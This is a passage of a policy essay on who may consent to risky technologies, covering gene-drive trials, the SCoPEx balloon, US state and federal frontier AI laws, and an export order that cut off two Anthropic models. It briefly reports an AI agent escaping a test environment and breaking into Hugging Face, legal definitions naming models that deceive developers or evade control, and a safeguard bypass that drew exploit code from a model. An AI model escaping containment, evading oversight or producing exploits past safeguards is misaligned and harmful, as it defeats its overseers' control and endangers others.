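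A self-propagating gene drive keeps spreading as long as its carriers meet new mates. In the twentieth century, a natural stretch of DNA called the P element, which also favours its own inheritance, spread to every wild population of one fruit fly species, on six continents, within about 50 years.

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who helped found Mice Against Ticks, was the first to propose using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change a species permanently in this way, according to CBS News. But his group told the islanders that it would not build a self-propagating drive under any circumstances, because the drive would probably spread to the mainland and every other population of white-footed mice.

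The current plan uses no gene drive and depends on releasing enough mice. For example, the researchers might release 300 engineered mice in a field in spring, when it holds only 100 wild ones. Predators and limited food should keep the autumn population within its usual range of 500 to 800. The resistance would fade over decades, and the islanders could remove it sooner by trapping mice and bringing in ordinary ones.

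The researchers had also offered to work on a "daisy drive", which spreads for some generations and then dies out. A daisy drive would need far fewer mice, but the preference for native DNA ruled out building the CRISPR version into the mice.

Other scientists think a host country's approval should be enough for a small trial, even of a gene drive. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, complain that people debating global rules confuse small trials with large-scale use. They want confined trials to start soon, overseen by the host country's regulators.

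Esvelt (2025), in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, shares their frustration but replies that geography cannot confine a self-propagating drive. A single pregnant mosquito in a vehicle could carry the drive out of the trial area. People can also move animals or diseases on purpose, as when someone smuggled a rabbit virus from Australia into New Zealand. The only well-demonstrated way to recall such a drive is to release another drive that overwrites it.

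Esvelt would instead test designs that stay local, which need agreement only from communities in the trial region. He argues that consulting millions of people across sub-Saharan Africa is not feasible, and that critics have blocked all progress by demanding the same consultation for local designs. His argument depends on the designs staying local in the wild, as they have in models and experiments. Only field trials can confirm that they do.

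### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, hopes to reduce malaria by releasing gene-drive mosquitoes. According to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026), nobody had released such mosquitoes by November 2026, and the consortium hopes to hold a field trial in an African country by 2030. The consortium began in Burkina Faso with modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive.

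The team made its first mosquito release in Bana, a village of about 760 people. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team first held 35 interviews and 15 group discussions to learn how the village made decisions. Villagers put great weight on a person's spoken word, but the researchers needed a record, so the two sides spent a long time agreeing on how to document the decision.

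The project then audited itself against 49 criteria. One was whether villagers could explain the release in their own words. The auditors also checked whether villagers knew it would not protect them from malaria. On 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 sterile modified male mosquitoes and about 8,500 of their unmodified siblings, to study how long the modified ones survived and how far they flew.

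Before the release, Moloo doubted in *Cutting Corners on Consent* that the villagers' consent was properly informed. She found that people on the outskirts of Bana knew much less about the project than those in the centre, and that their only source of information was Target Malaria. Her conversations were not a survey, and the later audit may have found better understanding. But the auditors belonged to the organisation that wanted to carry out the release, so their approval is not independent evidence.

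The second release had more official backing. Target Malaria (2025) lists a biosafety permit dated 11 July 2025, an environmental permit dated 15 July, approval from an ethics committee, and agreement from the villages. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*. They were fertile, but nearly all their offspring would be male, and males do not bite people.

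On 18 August, the authorities told the team to suspend its work. Four days later, the research ministry announced that it had ended the whole project. The ministry had sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and planned to destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025).

Sources differ on the government's reasons. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, found that the ministry's announcement gave none, while UA.News lists biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Kupferschmidt reports that the government cited a lack of public support, after a disinformation campaign against the project.

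The villages could therefore agree to host the work but had no power to keep it going. A national government can reasonably claim a say over a programme meant to end in a nationwide release. But this government has a weaker claim than most to speak for its people, because its leader, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, took power in a coup in 2022.

A national decision would still be too narrow for a self-propagating drive. Moloo notes that winds can carry mosquitoes hundreds of miles, and Burkina Faso has six neighbours. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, told reporters that each country should keep the right to make the final decision. That works for mosquitoes that stay in one country, but a self-propagating drive could spread from a country that approved it into a neighbour that refused it.

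Refusing also affects other people. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. A country that blocked an effective gene drive might leave both its own people and its neighbours with more malaria.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Free, prior and informed consent means that a community agrees to the work before it begins, without pressure and with a proper understanding of it. Cooper, in *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment*, traces its legal basis to the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and to Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization. The Declaration is not a treaty, and the Convention binds only countries that have ratified it, which Sweden has not. Both protect indigenous peoples, so most residents of Nantucket could not rely on them.

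There is also no agreed standard for what consent involves. Some interpret it as a duty to consult, which Cooper warns can become a formality. His example is the Storheia wind farm in Norway, which went ahead despite objections and its harm to reindeer herding. Others interpret it as sharing the power to decide with the community.

In November 2018 the 196 member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty on protecting wildlife and ecosystems, extended the idea to gene drives. Their decision calls on governments to see that the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities is sought or obtained where appropriate, in line with national law. Moloo summarizes it more strongly, as saying that anyone seeking to release gene-drive organisms, even for research, should obtain this consent from potentially affected communities. The convention's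 decisions are not binding in the way the treaty is, and the United States has never joined the treaty.

The 2018 decision did not cover the mosquitoes in Bana and Souroukoudingan, because they carried no gene drive. For organisms that do carry one, the "potentially affected" communities might include everyone who lives alongside the species. *Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment* calls free, prior and informed consent impractical to apply directly to mosquito gene drives. According to *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, national regulators would decide on the first trials, usually under laws based on the Cartagena Protocol, a biosafety agreement under the same convention.

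The convention's members have also adopted a non-binding decision on geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate. It sets conditions on sunlight-reflecting projects that would significantly harm biodiversity across borders, but does not rule out small field studies, according to Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking, critics say* (2024).

### The SCoPEx balloon test

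The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a small field study in which Harvard University researchers wanted to learn how reflective particles behave in the stratosphere, since releasing them on a huge scale might cool the planet. The researchers planned eventually to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, mostly calcium carbonate, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*.

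The Keutsch Group, the Harvard team in charge, first had to test the balloon's equipment and arranged a flight for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden. The team said the flight would release no particles and would be fairly ordinary, since there were an estimated more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019. It had turned to Sweden partly because an American operator had cancelled.

The Saami Council represents organisations of the Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. In February 2021 it and three Swedish environmental groups demanded that the organisers cancel the flight. In their letter, *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (Saami Council, 2021), they objected that the project had reached an agreement with the launch company without any dialogue with the Sámi or the Swedish government. Harvard's review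 committee for the project also had no Swedish member. In *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, Talati (2024) acknowledges that Harvard had set up the committee late and for an experiment in the United States.

The committee recommended engaging the public in Sweden first, and the Harvard team agreed. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation then called off the summer flight, according to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). The public engagement never happened, and Harvard announced the end of SCoPEx in March 2024.

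The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a harmless test needs consent because of what it may lead to. SilverLining's *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University’s Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment* argues that public engagement should not directly influence decisions on small experiments, and that society should debate solar geoengineering as a whole through governments and larger research programmes. The Saami Council and its allies replied that the flight's whole purpose was to make a later release possible, so nobody could judge it in isolation. They wanted no further development of the technology without "full, global consensus on its acceptability".

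The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann have made a related objection to British plans for field trials. They argue that even small trials may develop a technology that somebody else could use on a large scale. O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, answer that such critics overlook what the experiments are for. Small releases can show how particles form and clump together, which climate models represent poorly. O'Loughlin and Visioni distinguish these experiments from feasibility tests, which show whether the equipment works. The Kiruna flight would have been closer to a feasibility test, so their defence applies less to it than to the release planned for later.

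The Saami Council's complaint about the process is convincing, and the Harvard team largely accepted it. The council's demand for global consensus is much harder to defend. No institution could establish one, and the same reasoning could rule out computer modelling, since that also helps develop the technology. Stopping research also has risks. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira said the world may one day need solar geoengineering urgently, according to Global Resilience Institute's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*.

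The dispute may also have made researchers more secretive. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, Louise Bedsworth, a former chair of Harvard's committee, quotes one of the project's lead investigators as saying that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Other researchers may well reach the same conclusion if openness gives opponents a chance to stop a project and no rule requires it.

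### Limiting a technology to the people who agreed to it

Mice Against Ticks suggests a practical way around the boundary problem. Assembling an electorate of everyone a technology affects is very hard, but researchers can sometimes choose a version whose effects are limited to an existing electorate. They can then ask that community for consent, start somewhere uninhabited, and keep a way to reverse the change.

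This method does not suit every aim. Particles released to cool the planet would spread around the world, and a local mosquito design would probably have to be released repeatedly to protect a continent. Buchthal and colleagues think malaria mosquitoes may do enough harm for countries to agree on a self-propagating drive.

Local trials may also lead to wider ones. Esvelt hopes they will build the evidence and public trust needed to approve self-propagating drives later. A village that agrees to host a local trial may therefore help bring about a release that affects people who never consented. The Saami Council raised a similar objection to the balloon.

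Some uses of AI can stay within the community that chose them. A city that wants an AI system to answer residents' questions or sort repair requests can hold hearings before it signs a contract, restrict the system to those tasks, and switch it off if residents object. Most of the people affected live in the city and can vote for its council, although the council can't control how the developer trained the model or what other customers do with it.

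A company cannot limit a model in this way once it has published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Weights do not reproduce by themselves as a gene drive does, but this offers little protection because anyone can copy and modify them cheaply. Developers also have no dependable way to recall every copy or to make published weights expire, as the mouse antibodies would.

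A model that stays on the company's own computers is easier to contain, because the company can refuse users in a particular country or withdraw the model altogether. Blocking the service in a country would still not protect it from a cyberattack that someone planned with the model elsewhere. Asking everyone at risk for consent would cover such harm, but any one person could veto the release if all of them had to agree.

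## California, New York and Washington: who sets the rules for frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California's legislature can regulate the companies themselves, while a township can regulate only their buildings. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first major American law on the safety of frontier models, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The legislators who wrote these laws answer only to voters in their own states, but companies sell the models around the world. The Trump administration argues that states should not make such rules.

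### What the two laws require

Both laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test their models for dangerous capabilities, what they do about them, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

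Neither law sets a safety standard or lets officials block a model because it is dangerous. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither explicitly requires any particular test. But both require a company to comply with its own framework, which makes its promises enforceable. If the framework commits the company to withhold models above some level of risk, releasing such a model would be illegal. The company could still weaken the framework beforehand, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

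New York finished amending its law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows California's law, with a few differences.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
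| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, at least every two years |

The penalties are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

The laws define catastrophic risk identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

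- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Lawful activity by the federal government does not count, which presumably excludes most military uses. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up gradually.

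The reporting rules also have gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). California's law might not require a developer to report a break-in like this. If nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, the law requires a report only when a model has deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

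### How a state's law reaches beyond the state

Sunbury's cap on electrical demand applies only to buildings in Sunbury, but a rule about a model reaches much further because a company trains the model once and then offers it everywhere. The risk assessment a company writes for California also covers the model that people use in Texas and Kenya, and anyone can read the published summary. A company could prepare its models less carefully for other markets, but it would save little by doing so.

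The RAISE Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. This includes models that New Yorkers use, so a company based elsewhere can avoid the law only by keeping its model out of the state. SB 53 has no such geographic limit, and Gluck notes that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for places beyond California. Either state would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no money or staff in the United States.

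Outsiders get some protection from these laws but had no say in them. The definition of catastrophic risk does not require the victims to be Californians, so companies must also consider dangers to people in Ohio or Bolivia. But those people could not vote for the legislators who chose the thresholds, and they may not hear about an incident. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the federal government and state agencies but does not mention foreign governments.

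California's SB 53 also overrides any local law passed since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot set stricter rules for the companies based there. When a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law, it is called preemption, and many state politicians object when Congress proposes to preempt state laws.

### The preemption dispute

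In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The research institute LawAI compares the ban with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which removed many federal rules on airlines and stopped states from replacing them, but only for rates, routes and services. The AI ban would have covered almost any state law regulating AI models or automated decisions. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

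Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. Agencies also had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

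An executive order can direct federal lawyers and money, but it cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that she called it part of a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind.

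On 20 March 2026, the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress to pass legislation overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the framework thin on details.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 banned algorithmic discrimination and placed extensive duties on developers. Trump's order criticised the law by name, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they were probably not the only cause, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, had found the previous September that Colorado's leaders were already considering revisions.

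In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill would, for three years, have blocked state laws on how developers build models but left states free to regulate how people use them. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock considered it the best federal proposal yet on frontier safety but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws.

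Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on catastrophic risk, on 23 July. Like the state laws, it would require companies to publish safety information and report incidents. It would also require audits by independent auditors licensed by the government. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Neither California nor New York has given its officials that power. But the bill would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

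Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It would now leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of these proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The administration still has no court ruling or statute that overrides these laws, though it has used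 other federal powers to control the release of individual models.

### Rival ways to divide authority

The White House framework would let local authorities decide where data centres can be built. States could decide how to use AI in their own services, and could enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children. But they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*. States and towns would keep the decisions that matter least to global AI risk. For example, California could not require a developer to report that it had lost control of a model, though Monterey Park could still ban a data centre.

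Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The National Governors Association took a similar position in November, saying that the federal government should oversee risks of national and international scope and that states should govern AI in areas they already oversee (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

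Fiefia's division fits the principle of subsidiarity fairly well. Utah can prosecute someone who uses a deepfake to defraud its residents, but it can do little about a virus that someone designs in another state with a model's help. It is harder to say what to do until Congress acts. Fiefia himself proposed a Utah law that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, much the same requirements as in SB 53. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to bring it back.

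Other people accept a national rule only if states can go beyond it. Floor preemption lets states set stricter rules than the federal minimum, while ceiling preemption forbids them from exceeding the federal standard. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, who complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Butler wants Congress to match the strongest protections that any state has adopted.

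It may be hard to tell which of two laws is stronger. If Congress copied the RAISE Act, the federal law would presumably override California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which is weaker than New York's 72 hours. California's protection for whistleblowers, which has no equivalent in New York, would survive if courts compared the laws one provision at a time. It is much less clear what would happen if they compared each law as a whole. Trahan has not yet released the full text of her revision, so we don't yet know how she would settle this.

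### Arguments for one national rule

About eight in nine Americans live outside California and cannot vote for its legislature. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues that federal control of interstate commerce stops large states from gaining power over AI across the country. The R Street Institute's *Congress has fresh chance to address AI governance* calls a related worry "Californication". This complaint is about spillovers from one state to others, and it applies even if federal law sets a minimum standard, because California could still adopt a stricter rule that companies would follow everywhere.

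The complaint is weak against SB 53. Other Americans lose little when a company in San Francisco has to publish its safety plans, and they may be safer for it. The requirement easily passes Stilz's test of not seriously harming outsiders. An unsafe model would affect other states far more than this requirement does, so California's legislators would also have affected outsiders by doing nothing. The complaint would be stronger if California banned training frontier models, because people everywhere would then lose the benefits.

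A better argument for federal control concerns knowledge. A Lawfare article about SB 1047, an earlier California bill, raises the question of how state legislators can weigh safety against the needs of a strategically important industry without access to classified intelligence. This matters for weapons because officials may be unable to judge how much a model helps an attacker without knowing what attackers can already do. The Carnegie Endowment also finds that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, where the federal government is building unique expertise. These are reasons for Washington to write federal rules, but they do little to justify blocking state rules while there are no federal ones.

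Industry groups also argue that following fifty sets of rules is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion is extra tax revenue that the association's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, for which CCIA used its own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of SB 53.

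State legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Yet the Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not arrived, and that most states were regulating particular uses of AI. New York's legislators amended their frontier safety law, bringing it closer to California's. The business group Tech:NYC welcomed this in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) as a step towards reducing the patchwork of state rules. A developer meets both states' deadlines if it reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger.

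Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gives a better example of conflicting rules. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. That sounds like a problem for a small business. But both Fiefia and Trump's executive order would leave child safety to the states, so a national law on frontier models would not resolve that conflict.

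Supporters of preemption also cite competition with China. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. SB 53 seems unlikely to have this effect, since California's legislators noted in the law that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Heavier rules, such as requiring approval before each release, could slow American companies, but they would do so just as much if Congress wrote them. The competition argument is therefore mainly a case for light rules, whichever government makes them.

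### Arguments for state action

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", which try out policies that Congress can later copy. New York's legislators borrowed most of California's law, and Mondaq describes the June draft as turning the states' approach into national policy, so the states have given Congress a policy to copy. They have been less useful for finding out which rules work. A good experiment would compare similar companies under different rules, but the same few companies follow both states' laws with the same models.

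States can also act faster than Congress. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to Newsom's signature. New York was slower because its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the law takes effect a year and a half later. Both states had still finished their laws before Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft. Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and criticised a three-year preemption provision in the FRONTIER Act because it could stop states from responding to new risks.

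The best argument for state action is probably that Congress has not acted. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Trump dismissed their calls and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. If the states had waited for Congress, there would have been no laws like these requiring large developers to follow their own safety promises. This argument will be much weaker if the new Congress passes a strong law. A federal regulator able to suspend dangerous development would protect people better than either state can now.

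### Whether the same argument leads beyond Washington

The argument that Californians should not set rules for the other eight-ninths of Americans also seems to apply to Americans setting rules for the rest of the world, since only about one person in 24 lives in the United States. When the governors assign risks of "international scope" to Washington, they give Congress decisions about people who have no more say in its elections than Ohioans have in California's.

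The cost argument also applies internationally, since a company that dislikes following fifty state laws would presumably prefer one worldwide standard to a different law in every country. No American law, state or federal, can stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model in China. The FRONTIER Act would cover AI in "interstate and foreign commerce", according to its official title in BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but it would not cover a model that never enters American commerce. If the fear is that American companies will hold back while Chinese ones race ahead, an agreement covering both would address it better than a looser American law.

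Other parts of the case for federal authority do not carry over to a global authority. Ohioans and Californians both elect members of Congress and already accept that it can overrule their states. There is no world legislature with that standing, and Stilz's example of an annexed Germany suggests that a worldwide vote could not create one. Governments would also be reluctant to share classified intelligence with an international regulator, and a treaty among rivals would probably take longer than an act of Congress.

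The spillover argument therefore supports international rules for catastrophic risk, provided that some body can make them effective and be held accountable for them. It does not support moving rules on child safety or fraud above the national level. An international minimum standard would preserve more self-government than a single world standard, because each country could still set stricter rules. Countries would lose the option of looser rules only for risks that seriously endanger people elsewhere. Until such a minimum exists, national governments are in much the same position as California was in 2025 and have good reason to regulate the developers they can reach.

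## The American order that cut off two AI models worldwide

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used a power over AI developers that no American state has. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By that night nobody, including Americans, could use either model.

Anthropic had released both models, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations to defend their own systems, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's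 *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organisations could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

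He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer either model abroad, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But its foreign partners had to wait for Mythos 5 while the company discussed wider access with the government.

### The legal basis

Export controls let the American government require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can privately impose a licence requirement on one company through an "is-informed" letter. It has done this fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations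 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic, however, covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

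Both grounds look weak. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a request to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, but never receives the model. The department had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already could. The other ground, a rule about Chinese and Russian spies, doesn't seem to justify requiring a licence for Canadians.

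An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress from both parties, including Obernolte, asked Lutnick to state his legal authority, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access. The government withdrew the controls so quickly that the courts may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

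### The security concern and the terms of release

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services could use the models.

A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing special. In its tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the code.

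Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also wrote in an open letter that the company's models were good, though not uniquely good, at finding flaws. The government has not published its evidence, so it may have known about something worse. Judging by what is public, the bypass was a weak reason for a worldwide cut-off.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the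 controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The reported terms did not guarantee access for anyone abroad.

### Who lost access without a say

Fable 5's users abroad had no part in the decision. Neither did Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom had presumably helped build the models. The foreign staff who work in San Francisco live under American law, so even the all-subjected principle would give them a say, but they cannot vote in American elections.

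The order also disrupted an effort to protect important software in other countries. In April, Anthropic had given about 50 organisations an earlier model, Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names Canada, France and the Netherlands among those countries.

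The order did not name Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available, so these organisations presumably lost only the newer version. The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of securing it through weeks of talks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Foreign governments could complain, but they had no formal way to contest the order. Leaders of the G7 group of large democracies met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other technology executives in France that week. But they did not discuss the order, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic's technical staff, by contrast, met American officials almost daily.

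Outsiders here mostly lost a benefit, whereas in the earlier cases they mostly faced a danger that someone else had created. Their position is therefore closer to that of Nozick's rejected suitors. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and people could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes as comparable, so most users were about as well off as they had been a week earlier.

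Organisations defending hospitals or banks had a stronger complaint, because they lost a tool for finding flaws while attackers could still use other models. A cut-off would also do far more damage once those organisations had spent years building their work around a model.

### The case for restricting the models

A government has a duty to protect its citizens. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who thought this ability had leaked into a public product had to act on incomplete evidence. Their order took a useful tool away from people for a few weeks, but if the officials were right, doing nothing might have let attackers break into power grids or banks.

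Restricting a dangerous model can protect foreigners too. A bank in Madrid is safer if nobody can use a public chatbot to break into it. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were insufficient. Stilz's rule against seriously endangering outsiders also supports such a restriction.

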